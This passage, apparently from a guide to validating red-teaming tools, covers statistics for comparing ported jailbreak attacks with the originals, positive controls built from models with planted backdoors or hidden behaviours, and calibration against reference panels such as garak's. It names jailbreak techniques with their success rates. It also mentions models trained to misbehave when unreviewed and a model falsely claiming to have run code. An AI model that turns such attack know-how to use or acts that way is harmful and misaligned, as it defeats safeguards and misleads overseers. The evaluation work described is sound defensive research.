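A tolerance has to allow for this margin. Fang and colleagues use a cutoff of 10 points to decide when to start repairs, and Sheng and colleagues use the same cutoff to decide which ports enter their common benchmark. With 50 requests and a success rate of 80%, two faithful runs would differ by more than 10 points about 21% of the time. A port whose true success rate was 10 points lower than the original's would pass about half the time.

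By the same arithmetic, perfect ports would have a mean absolute gap of about 5 points if every published and reproduced rate came from 50 independent requests. The 30 reproductions have a mean absolute gap of 5.9 points, which is not much larger. Under that assumption, only SATA-MLM's gap would fall outside its 95% margin. Some of the rates probably come from more requests, which would make chance a less likely explanation for the larger gaps.

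Running the port on more requests doesn't remove the uncertainty in the published figure. If a paper reports 80% from 50 requests drawn at random, that figure alone has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Using the same requests as the paper reduces the margin, because neither run can then draw an easier set. If 30 of the 50 requests always succeed and each of the other 20 succeeds half the time, the average is still 80%. Only the results for those 20 can vary between runs, so the margin drops from 16 points to about 12.

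A sensible tolerance is based on the smallest fault worth catching. Stopping the past-tense attack after one rewrite lowers the attack success rate by about 31 percentage points, which a test with 50 requests would usually detect. A missing example in a prompt might lower it by only 5 points, and detecting that takes either hundreds of requests or a more efficient comparison.

### Comparing request by request

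As with helper models, two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different requests. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 34% success rate against Vicuna-7B for both PAIR and GCG, although the two attacks work quite differently.

A paired comparison avoids this problem by recording both results for each request. Here is an invented example with 200 requests.

| | Port succeeds | Port fails |
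|---|---|---|
| Original succeeds | 152 | 10 |
| Original fails | 8 | 30 |

The original succeeds on 81% of requests and the port on 80%. The 182 requests on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference, so the uncertainty comes from the 18 on which they disagree. If b requests succeed only with the original and c only with the port, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a margin of 4.2 points, whereas two unpaired runs of 200 requests would have a margin of 7.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for comparing two models and for planning how many questions to use. The same methods work for comparing two attacks on one model.

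The disagreements can also help locate a fault. If all 10 requests on which only the original succeeds contain quotation marks, the port probably mishandles them, even though the overall success rates differ by only one percentage point.

Attacks that involve random choices will sometimes give different results when run again on the same request. The reviewer runs the original implementation twice on the same 200 requests to measure how often this happens. If the two runs disagree on 17 requests, then 18 disagreements between the port and the original could be due to randomness alone. If the original gives the same results both times, 18 disagreements point to a real difference in the code, the settings or the target's answers.

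Repeating the whole comparison narrows the margin further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between repeated answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of models, the variation between repeated answers was usually larger, and on a mathematics benchmark it was about twice as large. If all the disagreement in the example came from random variation between runs, averaging five runs of each attack would reduce the margin from 4.2 points to 1.9. Attacks may behave differently from mathematics questions, but running the original implementation twice will show whether repetition is likely to help.

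### Testing for equivalence

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two attacks are equally strong. With 50 requests, a 12-point shortfall may not be significant because the test is too small to detect it.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the port. The reviewer chooses a tolerance before the run, such as 5 points either way, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The port passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

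In the paired example, the difference is −1 point and the interval runs from about −4.5 to +2.5, so the port passes. If two unpaired runs of 50 requests both scored 80%, the interval would run from −13 to +13, and the port would fail because the result would be consistent with a port 10 points weaker than the original as well as with a perfect copy.

The number of requests needed depends heavily on whether the comparison is paired. If the port and the original both have a true success rate of 80% and the tolerance is 5 points, two independent runs need about 1,100 requests each for an 80% chance of passing. A paired comparison needs about 310 for the same chance if the two attacks' outcomes differ on 9% of requests, as in the example.

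A reviewer who only wants to find weaknesses can test the lower limit alone and accept any port that isn't much weaker than the original. A reviewer who wants to claim that the port reproduces the published technique needs to test both limits.

### Agreement near 0% or 100%

Close agreement can be very weak evidence that a port is correct if the target is so easy that almost any version of the attack succeeds. Suppose a single rewrite of a request succeeds 95% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent rewrites succeeds practically always. A faulty port that tries only one rewrite instead of 20 will still succeed on at least 48 of 50 requests (96%) about 54% of the time. That result would look like an excellent match for the original's 100%.

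Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated setting can be uninformative. Their GTA port reached 100%, matching the original paper, but a version built without the auditor reached 98%. In 15 of the 30 comparisons, the original paper's figure was above 90%, which left less than 10 points of room for an overshoot. All four large overshoots came from the other 15.

The usual margin formula is also unreliable when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. If both attacks succeed on all 50 requests, it gives a margin of zero, although a perfect score on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%.

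Sheng and colleagues' ports of SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer both matched the published result of 100%, which measured how often an image got past a safety filter. With the same requests and image model, the ports scored 53.0% and 50.3% when a judge also had to find the image harmful. The filter comparison did not test whether the ports produce harmful images as often as the original attacks do.

At the other extreme, if the original attack never succeeds, a port that sends blank messages will match its success rate exactly. All ten attacks in Sheng and colleagues' benchmark scored below 3.5% on GPT-image-2, so results on that model could hardly distinguish a good port from a broken one.

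This comparison works best on a target where the original attack succeeds roughly 30% to 70% of the time. If the only available target is too easy, the reviewer can limit both attacks to a single attempt or compare how many attempts each needs before its first success. If the target is too hard, the reviewer may get a usable success rate by switching to an older or smaller model or by giving both attacks the same larger budget.

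### When the original target is gone

Published figures for a hosted model are hard to check once the provider retires it. The 30 reproductions targeted GPT-4 in nine cases, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in twenty, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gave October 2025 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months after giving notice. After that, nobody will be able to repeat any of the 30 comparisons through the ordinary services, although OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for retired models.

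The provider's recommended replacement model can't stand in for the old target. If a port scores 20% on the new model and the paper reported 80% on the old one, a reader can infer almost nothing about the port from the difference. Even the faithful DeepInception port scored 0% on GPT-5.1.

The reviewer can compare the original code and the port without the old target model. Running both on any available model that gives a middling success rate works just as well. This leaves open only whether the original code would still reproduce its published figure.

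Many papers also report results for a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2 or Vicuna. Reviewers can run those models years later, so these results are often better for comparison than the main result for a hosted model. When a hosted target is about to be withdrawn, it is worth running the original code on it one last time and saving every prompt, answer and verdict. Later reviewers can then rejudge the saved answers and compare the port's prompts with the original's, but they can't find out how the old target would have answered a new prompt.

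### When there is no code to run

Released code may be missing, incomplete or impossible to run. Conventional software security has the same problem with proofs of concept, which demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities. The testers failed to reproduce 32 even after extra work, in 22 cases because they couldn't set up the necessary software environment and in 8 because the vulnerability report lacked essential information. Failing to run an old attack is therefore weak evidence that it never worked.

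If the original code is unavailable, the reviewer should compare the port with as many of the paper's results as possible, because a faulty port is less likely to match a whole pattern by luck than a single number. For example, a port of the past-tense attack should come close to the published success rates for both one rewrite and 20, and its success rate should level off after about the same number of rewrites.

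Another option is to have two people independently write ports from the paper and compare them request by request. If the ports disagree more than chance would explain, the paper is probably ambiguous or one of the ports is wrong. Agreement is less conclusive, because both people may have filled a gap in the paper with the same wrong guess. The paper's authors may be able to answer such questions or share their logs.

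Some missing pieces, such as trained weights, can't be guessed. R2A, one of the image attacks that Sheng and colleagues reproduced, uses a trained attacker model, but its authors never released the weights. The port had to use a simpler version of the method without that training, and it scored 79.1% instead of the published 90.0%. Sheng and colleagues left it out of their common benchmark. A tool that includes such a port should label it as a variant, because the port's results don't measure how well the trained attacker would have done.

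## Testing the attack on weaknesses known to exist

A positive control is a target known to have the weakness that the attack exploits. If the attack fails on it, the fault lies in the attack or in the tool that runs it. A reviewer can run this test without the original code or a published success rate, and the test can expose a fault that a ported version of the attack copied from the original.

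*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, warns that it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model. It recommends trying each new attack on models with known weaknesses or models made insecure on purpose.

### Cheap checks from image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier searches for an adversarial example, a picture with changes so small that a person would barely notice them, but which the classifier mislabels. A distortion limit sets how far the attack may change the picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five results that suggest an attack is missing examples that exist:

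- The attack doesn't reach 100% success without a distortion limit, when it could simply turn a cat into a dog.
- A much higher distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many.
- An attack that sees only the classifier's outputs beats one that can use its gradients.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more samples, finds examples that the attack missed.

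The 2019 guide adds two checks. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't raise the success rate, since a rise means the attack had stopped too early. And if the tester removes the defence and the model still seems robust, something other than the defence is probably making the attack fail.

People sometimes dispute the results of these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. A reply in Sabre's defence argued that a many-step attack need not beat a single-step one, because the usual implementations keep changing images that the classifier already mislabels. That may be so, but an attack that can undo its own success has a fault, much like the one Pintor and colleagues found in four software libraries, and the remedy is to repair it.

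An attack can also pass all five checks and still be too weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the classifier. In one experiment, a standard ten-step attack left the classifier 50.9% accurate without the noise and 60.6% accurate with it, so the defence seemed to help. But the noise also made each gradient unreliable. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at every step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, lower than the 50.9% without it.

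*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) adds four defences that look more robust than they are and that the checks don't flag. Against one of them, Sense, the results followed the pattern a sound attack would produce. A single-step attack succeeded on 27% of pictures, a many-step attack on 40%, an unlimited attack on 100% and random search on 0%.

### The faults in DeepSec

DeepSec was an early counterpart of today's red-teaming tools. The developers' page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences implemented on one platform. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) compared four of the attacks with other implementations or earlier results.

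| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 30.4% | 66%, with Carlini's code on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, with the official code |
| BIM (many steps) | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| PGD (many steps) | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |

Chance can't explain the gap for FGSM. Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average.

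DeepSec's developers could have noticed a problem without using anyone else's code. One of their tables showed an attack succeeding less often with a distortion limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey, at which point no classifier can do better than guess.

Carlini also objected that DeepSec made its adversarial images on undefended classifiers and then reused them on the defended ones. In a GitHub thread that carlini (2019) started, DeepSec's side replied that nobody can prove that an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence, is the best possible. That is true, but a positive control doesn't require the best attack. According to Carlini's critique, the best attacks of the time had already reduced most of DeepSec's defences to 0% robustness. An attack that did badly against one of those defences was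 therefore too weak.

All four attacks, and the one defence that Carlini examined, had at least one significant flaw. Carlini did not examine the other 12 attacks.

### The binarization test

A new defence has no record of successful attacks, so testers can't use it as a positive control. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solve this by making a vulnerable copy of the classifier under test. Their binarization test keeps the classifier's feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and replaces the last layer, called the readout, which turns those numbers into a label.

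1. Take a clean picture. Make 999 random variants inside the distortion limit and one variant exactly at the limit.
2. Run all of these pictures through the original feature extractor.
3. Train a new readout that gives one label to the clean picture and its 999 inner variants, and another label to the variant at the limit. If the readout can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. The variant at the limit is now an adversarial example, because the attack is allowed to reach it and the new classifier labels it differently from the clean picture.
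5. Run the original attack on the new classifier with its original settings.
6. Run a random search with roughly as many samples as the attack made queries.
7. Repeat for many pictures, 512 in the paper, and compare the two success rates.

Since the feature extractor hasn't changed, most things that hinder the attack in the original defence should also hinder it here. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new readout so that its outputs cover the same range as the original's, because some weak attacks fail when the outputs are very large or very small.

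Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. To pass, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of the pictures, and 11 of the 13 evaluations failed. We know all 13 were flawed because other researchers had already broken 11 of the defences and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The test therefore caught 85% of the flawed evaluations, but with only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%. The 85% is not an estimate of how many published evaluations are flawed.

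The best evidence for the test comes from the two defences that nobody had broken before. In one evaluation, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues then discovered that part of the classifier changed during the attack. They fixed this and increased the attack from 20 to 75 steps. The attack then scored 100% on the test, and the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

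The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, and the original attack ignored the detector. An attack like that could still pass if the detector rarely rejected anything in the modified task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a second version of the test, in which the attack has to find a picture that the detector rejects, and they require an attack to pass both versions. The original attack scored 26% and 63%, while a new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

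### What the binarization test missed

One of the two flawed evaluations that passed the binarization test used a correct attack but gave it the wrong labels. The attack was set to move each picture away from the label the classifier had predicted, instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified classifier labels every clean picture correctly. A red-teaming tool can have the same kind of fault, so a positive control should run through the whole tool, with the settings users get.

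In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one. Moving the new readout's decision boundary closer to the planted example makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this with three attacks on one defence. The two weaker attacks found fewer examples as the test became harder, while the strongest still found all of them.

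A test can also be so hard that even an attack that breaks the real defence fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. Most attacks would eventually pass under that procedure, so a pass is evidence of an effective attack only if random search does clearly worse on the same version.

An attack's real successes still count if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still scored below 95%, which suggests even stronger attacks exist.

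### Six signs of a failing attack

A positive control can show that an attack fails without showing why. For gradient attacks, Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators that software can calculate, each with a remedy.

| Problem | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be calculated | Replace the troublesome part with an approximation |
| Noisy gradients | Tiny changes to the picture change the attack's score by 10% or more | Average over many nearby pictures |
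| Discarded success | The last picture fails, but an earlier one worked | Return the best picture |
| Stopping too early | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Attack on a stand-in | The attack fools a substitute model but not the target | Include the whole defence in the search |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a distortion limit | Change what the attack optimises |

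They tried the indicators on defences whose evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong. One defence made the gradients impossible to calculate, and the classifier seemed to be 95% accurate under attack. After the attack was fixed, accuracy was 1%. Another defence triggered four of the six indicators, and fixing the attack reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators were still triggered, so a better attack might have reduced accuracy further.

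None of the indicators triggered for an ordinary robust classifier that kept 48% accuracy under attack, so they don't flag every attack that often fails. Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out a stronger attack. They also examined six newer defences, and against each one an attack with no distortion limit failed on at least two of ten pictures. They consider the evaluations of all six defences unreliable.

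### Adapting the checks to language models

Some of these checks work for text attacks with little change. More attempts should not lower a best-of-k success rate by more than chance would explain. If doubling the number of rewrites still raises the rate, the attack hasn't reached its full strength. Repeating the plain request replaces random search as the baseline. A tester can also remove an application's input filter and run the attack again. If the attack fails just as often without the filter, its earlier failures are not evidence that the filter works.

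Several of the six indicators also have counterparts in automated red-teaming. For example, a loop that rewrites prompts may discard an early success or stop while its scores are still rising, and a prompt that works on a substitute model may fail on the target.

But text attacks have no equivalent of unlimited distortion, which lets an image attack replace the whole picture. No amount of rewriting a prompt is certain to make a language model comply. The tester therefore has to plant a weakness and confirm that it is there. It should be one that the attack is designed to find, as in these examples.

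| Attack | Planted weakness | Likely fault if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The target refuses plain requests but answers encoded ones | The tool garbles the encoding |
| Repeated sampling | The target answers one request in 20 at random | The tool makes too few attempts |
| Rewriting loop | Each refusal names the wording that caused it, and the target answers once that wording is gone | The helper model doesn't receive the refusals |
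| Multi-turn | The target answers only after three related questions | The tool loses the conversation history |
| Prompt injection | The target follows any instruction in an email | The email never reaches the target |

A tester can build simple versions of known weaknesses with a few lines of code around a model, or train them into the model. The forbidden answer can be a harmless codeword. The judge then only has to look for that word, so its errors don't affect the result, and nobody has to generate dangerous text.

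Before using a control, the tester should send the target an input that is certain to trigger the weakness. The tester also needs a copy of the target that lacks the weakness but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the attack succeeds as often on the copy as on the target, it hasn't found the planted weakness.

### Models with planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its behaviour each time. Another model judged whether any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

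These figures estimate sensitivity, the probability that a method succeeds when the weakness is present. But they describe auditing agents, which had to name an unknown tendency, whereas an attack generator has to obtain a particular response.

Sensitivity depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The models learned it from either documents describing it or example conversations, then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who used only the easiest group would greatly overestimate the agent's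 sensitivity.

The estimates may also be slightly high because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the averages. A developer who adjusts an attack until it passes a set of controls should measure its sensitivity on a different set.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing attack generators. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system message indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained a clean twin of each model on the same user prompts, but always with good answers.

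They then ran ten attacks on all ten models, collecting 100 responses from each model per attack. Five of the attacks supplied the opening words of the model's answer, and five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. Under every attack, the planted models showed the bad behaviour at a rate indistinguishable from that of their twins. Without the twins for comparison, a tester could have counted every bad answer as a discovery of the planted behaviour.

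Kane and colleagues found that the hidden behaviours were still present in the planted models. When they trained 5% of each model's adjustable parameters on examples of the bad behaviour, the planted models learned it faster than their twins without the planted behaviour. This method requires examples of the behaviour and the ability to train the model, so it can't replace an attack, but it can help confirm that a control contains the weakness.

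Backdoors are planted weaknesses that are harder to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a set of 122 openly available language models, about half of which have a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase. In the 12 models from the TrojAI programme, the triggers are random sentences of 5 to 20 words. The set is meant for testing scanners that search for backdoors, and the clean models can be used to measure false alarms. An ordinary jailbreak generator would have almost no chance of guessing a random sentence, so its failure to find one is weak evidence of how well it finds the weaknesses it was designed for.

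### How planted weaknesses differ from natural ones

Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internals, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. This difference mostly helps methods that look inside the model. Planting can also weaken a model's refusals in general, so that an attack succeeds without using the planted weakness. Running the same attack on a twin with similar training but no planted weakness helps to reveal this.

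Planted weaknesses can also be harder to find than natural ones, as with backdoor triggers and models trained not to confess. A planted weakness often depends on a single condition, such as a phrase or a kind of system message. Natural failures to refuse are usually less clear-cut. As the past-tense attack showed, a model may reject two versions of a request and answer a third. An attack that tries many wordings would work well against that model but poorly against one with a single trigger.

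Testers can avoid this problem by using natural weaknesses that someone has already documented. Kane and colleagues used two. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that cause the second behaviour.

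Documented weaknesses are ones that some method has already found, so they probably include too many easy ones. Testing on both planted and documented weaknesses is safer than testing on either kind alone, and a report should give the sensitivity for each kind separately.

### What a failed attack shows

Once the tester has an estimate of sensitivity, Bayes' rule shows how much a failed attack should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the target has the weakness, and let s be the attack's sensitivity. If the attack never succeeds on a target without the weakness, then

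P(weakness, given failure) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 of 200 targets have the weakness. An attack with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses 10 of them and also fails on all 100 targets without the weakness, so 10 of its 110 failures, or 9%, are on weak targets. An attack with a sensitivity of 0.2 misses 80 weak targets, so 80 of its 180 failures, or 44%, are on weak targets. When the second attack fails, the probability that the target has the weakness is barely lower than the initial 50%.

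| Sensitivity | 20% likely beforehand | 50% likely beforehand | 90% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 44% | 88% |

The last column matters because high starting probabilities are often realistic. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they tested. If a new defence has a 90% chance of being breakable and an attack with a sensitivity of 0.9 fails against it, the defence still has a nearly 50% chance of being breakable.

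The sensitivity in the formula has to describe the whole test, including the budget, the number of requests and the judge. If an attack obtains the forbidden answer on 90% of controls and the judge recognises 85% of those answers, the test's sensitivity is about 77%.

A judge that accepts too much can instead make a useless attack appear to work. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that the pattern-matching judges in most red-teaming tools accept about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless responses. With such a judge, an attack that does nothing would appear to succeed on about 30% of the controls and just as often on the clean twins.

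To allow for false successes, the tester measures the success rate f on the clean twins and replaces (1 − p) in the formula with (1 − p)(1 − f). If s and f are equal, the result is p, and a failed attack provides no information. This is roughly true of the ten attacks that Kane and colleagues tried.

### How many controls to run

An attack that passes every control may still have a sensitivity below 100%. If it passes all n independent controls, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n).

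| Controls passed | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Two failures in 20 would lower the bound from 86% to about 72%. If sensitivity is 86% and the weakness had a 50% chance of being present before the test, a failed attack leaves a 12% chance that it is present.

The bound assumes that the controls are a random sample of the weaknesses that matter. Twenty requests to one model with a planted weakness are therefore closer to one control than to 20. In *AuditBench*, the agent using ordinary chat found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to give in to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. A tester who had tried only the first behaviour would have measured a sensitivity of 94%, and more runs on that behaviour would not have corrected the estimate.

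If an attack finds all 20 weaknesses planted as controls, the result supports a sensitivity of at least 86% only for weaknesses of the kind planted. Suppose a target has a 50% chance of having a weakness, which is equally likely to be of either of two kinds, and the attack finds the first kind 90% of the time and the second 20%. The attack's average sensitivity is 55%, so after it fails, there is still a 31% chance that the target has a weakness. If it does, the chance that the weakness is of the second kind is 89%. More controls of the first kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not help the attack find weaknesses of the second kind.

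## Calibrating the attack on a panel of reference models

A reference panel is a set of ordinary models that a tester keeps to show what success rate to expect from an attack. Suppose an attack that has passed its positive controls succeeds on 10% of requests against a new model. If the same attack, with the same budget and judge, succeeded on 60% to 90% of requests against each of the eight models in a panel, the new model is unusually resistant to it. If it succeeded on only 5% to 15% against those eight, the new model's resistance is typical, and the attack may be too weak to tell any of the models apart. Unlike a model with a planted weakness, a panel can't prove that an attack works.

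### Choosing the panel

*Calibration*, a document for NVIDIA's scanner garak, gives criteria for choosing the panel, which it calls a "bag". The panel needs enough models for usable statistics but few enough to run. It should contain recent models from three size bands (1 to 10 billion parameters, 11 to 99 billion, and 100 billion or more), with at most two from any provider. Garak's developers prefer models with downloadable weights because those are the easiest to test.

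Size matters because a small model may look robust only because it failed to decode a disguised request. The limit on models per provider matters because models from one company often share training data and safety methods, so five of them are less informative than five unrelated models. Downloadable weights also make a panel last longer, since providers can retire a hosted model at any time.

These criteria don't cover robustness, but the panel has to vary in it. The panel should include at least one model that nearly every attack breaks and one that few attacks break. It should also resemble the target. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, expect a system with added safety filters to resist attacks better than a bare model, so an application with an input filter will look robust compared with a panel of bare models even if its underlying model is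 weak.

Each panel model should also receive the plain requests. Maple and colleagues did this with eight open-weight models, 264 requests and 11 attacks. On average, 11.1% of answers were unsafe without an attack and 18.7% with one, a gap of 7.6 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

Three of those five models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, or the judge may have made errors. On such a model, an attack that scores 8% may draw fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests.

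### Four patterns

| Result on the panel | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on every model | Broken code, a weak technique, or a judge that misses successes | Run a positive control and read some rejected answers |
| Succeeds on every model | A strong attack, harmless requests, or a lenient judge | Send the plain requests and read some accepted answers |
| Separates the models | The models differ in resistance, or in their ability to understand the prompt | Send harmless questions in the same disguise |
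| Succeeds on one model only | An attack tuned to that model, an unusual weakness in it, or a fault that spares it | Read the answers and compare the token sequences sent to each model |

An attack is most useful for judging a new model when the reference models' scores on it differ, because the new model's score can then fall anywhere along their range. If the attack succeeds or fails on every reference model, the same result on a new model shows only that it responds to the attack like the others.

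The hardest pattern to interpret is an attack that succeeds on only one model. The attack may really be specific to that model, as when a gradient attack produces a string that works only on the model it was optimised for. But the same pattern can appear if the tool applies one model's chat template to the whole panel, or if the judge misreads one model's style of answer.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

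Fang and colleagues ran all 30 of their ports on ten models. They took the requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o as the judge throughout. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the easiest target, with an average success rate of 78.8% and no attack below 50%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B were nearly as easy, with averages of 74.5% and 71.4%.

Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94%. The hardest target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average of 9.1%. Half of the attacks never succeeded on it, and only five reached 20%. But Mousetrap, which has the target reconstruct a scrambled request step by step, succeeded 82% of the time, and RTS-Attack succeeded 51.1% of the time. Without those two attacks, the average would have been 5.0%, and a tester would have had little reason to suspect a serious weakness.

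All 30 attacks worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is some evidence that no port is completely broken. The evidence would be stronger if the matrix included plain requests, because GPT-3.5-Turbo may have answered some of the requests without any attack. The strongest attacks had success rates above 90% on eight of the ten models, but none did so on all ten.

The models don't form a single scale from weak to strong. Attacks that write the request as code, a query or an equation had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks that hide the request by scrambling or masking it averaged only 26.0% on GPT-5.1. A ranking of the panel's models that works well for one kind of attack may therefore work badly for another.

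Five of the ten models came from OpenAI, which would break garak's rule on providers. Following the rule might have made the panel somewhat worse, because both the weakest and the most resistant model on average were among those five. A trial run with a few different attacks is a better guide to how a model will behave than its provider's name.

### What a single model can hide

JAIL-CON-CIT, which interleaves the harmful request with a harmless one, succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B, 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B. EquaCode's success rate ranged from 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. A reviewer who tested ports only on GPT-OSS-120B might have rejected half the collection as broken. Fang and colleagues warn that conclusions from any single model may not generalise.

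Testing only on GPT-3.5-Turbo would cause the opposite mistake. All 30 ports would appear to work, and so might a port with a serious fault. Three models are a sensible minimum. An easy model reveals code that doesn't work at all, one that the attack beats about half the time reveals partial faults, and a hard, recent one shows whether the technique is still effective.

The third model identifies ports that, like DeepInception, match their papers' scores but fail on newer targets. The table compares the ports' scores on the models used in their papers with their scores on GPT-5.1.

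| Attack | On the model from its paper | On GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 90.6% (GPT-4o) | 94% |
| JAIL-CON-CVT | 78.1% (GPT-4o) | 90% |
| AIR | 100% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
| TAP | 86% (GPT-4o) | 0% |
| AIM | 88% (GPT-4) | 0% |

The two columns come from separate runs, some with different requests and judges, so small differences between them mean little. But these changes in setup are very unlikely to explain a drop from 86% or 88% to 0%. A tool that contained only TAP, AIM and DeepInception would have reported a 0% success rate on GPT-5.1 even if all three ports were perfect.

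The older attacks may have stopped working because GPT-5.1 resists the underlying trick, or because it resists only the published wording, and the scores don't show which. Maple and colleagues keep their own attack prompts secret partly because developers can train models on public ones. A tester can get some idea of the cause by rewording a fixed template and running it again. If the success rate recovers, the weakness is still there and the model was resisting only the published wording.

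### How garak calculates a Z-score

garak turns the comparison with a panel into a number. For each combination of a probe (the attack) and a detector (the judge), it calculates the pass rate, which is the share of responses that the detector did not count as successful attacks. It does this for every model in the panel and then places the target among them:

Z = (target's pass rate − panel's mean pass rate) / panel's standard deviation

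A Z-score of +1 means the target resisted the attack one standard deviation better than the panel's average. garak's developers describe scores above +1 as much better than average and scores below −1 as much worse. They call scores between −0.125 and +0.125 "competitive", a range that covers the middle 10% of a normal distribution.

The calibration file that garak used in May 2025 contains an entry for past-tense requests. On average, the panel's models passed 30.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points. A target that passed 60% of the time would score

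Z = (60 − 30.6) / 20.5 = +1.4

If the panel's scores follow a normal distribution, that is better than about 92% of comparable models. It is still a poor result in absolute terms, because the attack succeeded 40% of the time. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner grades both the pass rate and the Z-score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). To combine them into one overall figure, garak keeps the lower grade, according to its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*.

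Garak's *FAQ* says that comparing raw pass rates from different probes is meaningless because they have no common scale. Z-scores help somewhat by expressing each result relative to the same models. But the usual interpretation of a Z-score assumes that the panel's scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and for many entries in the calibration file they don't. The file includes a statistical test of this assumption for each entry.

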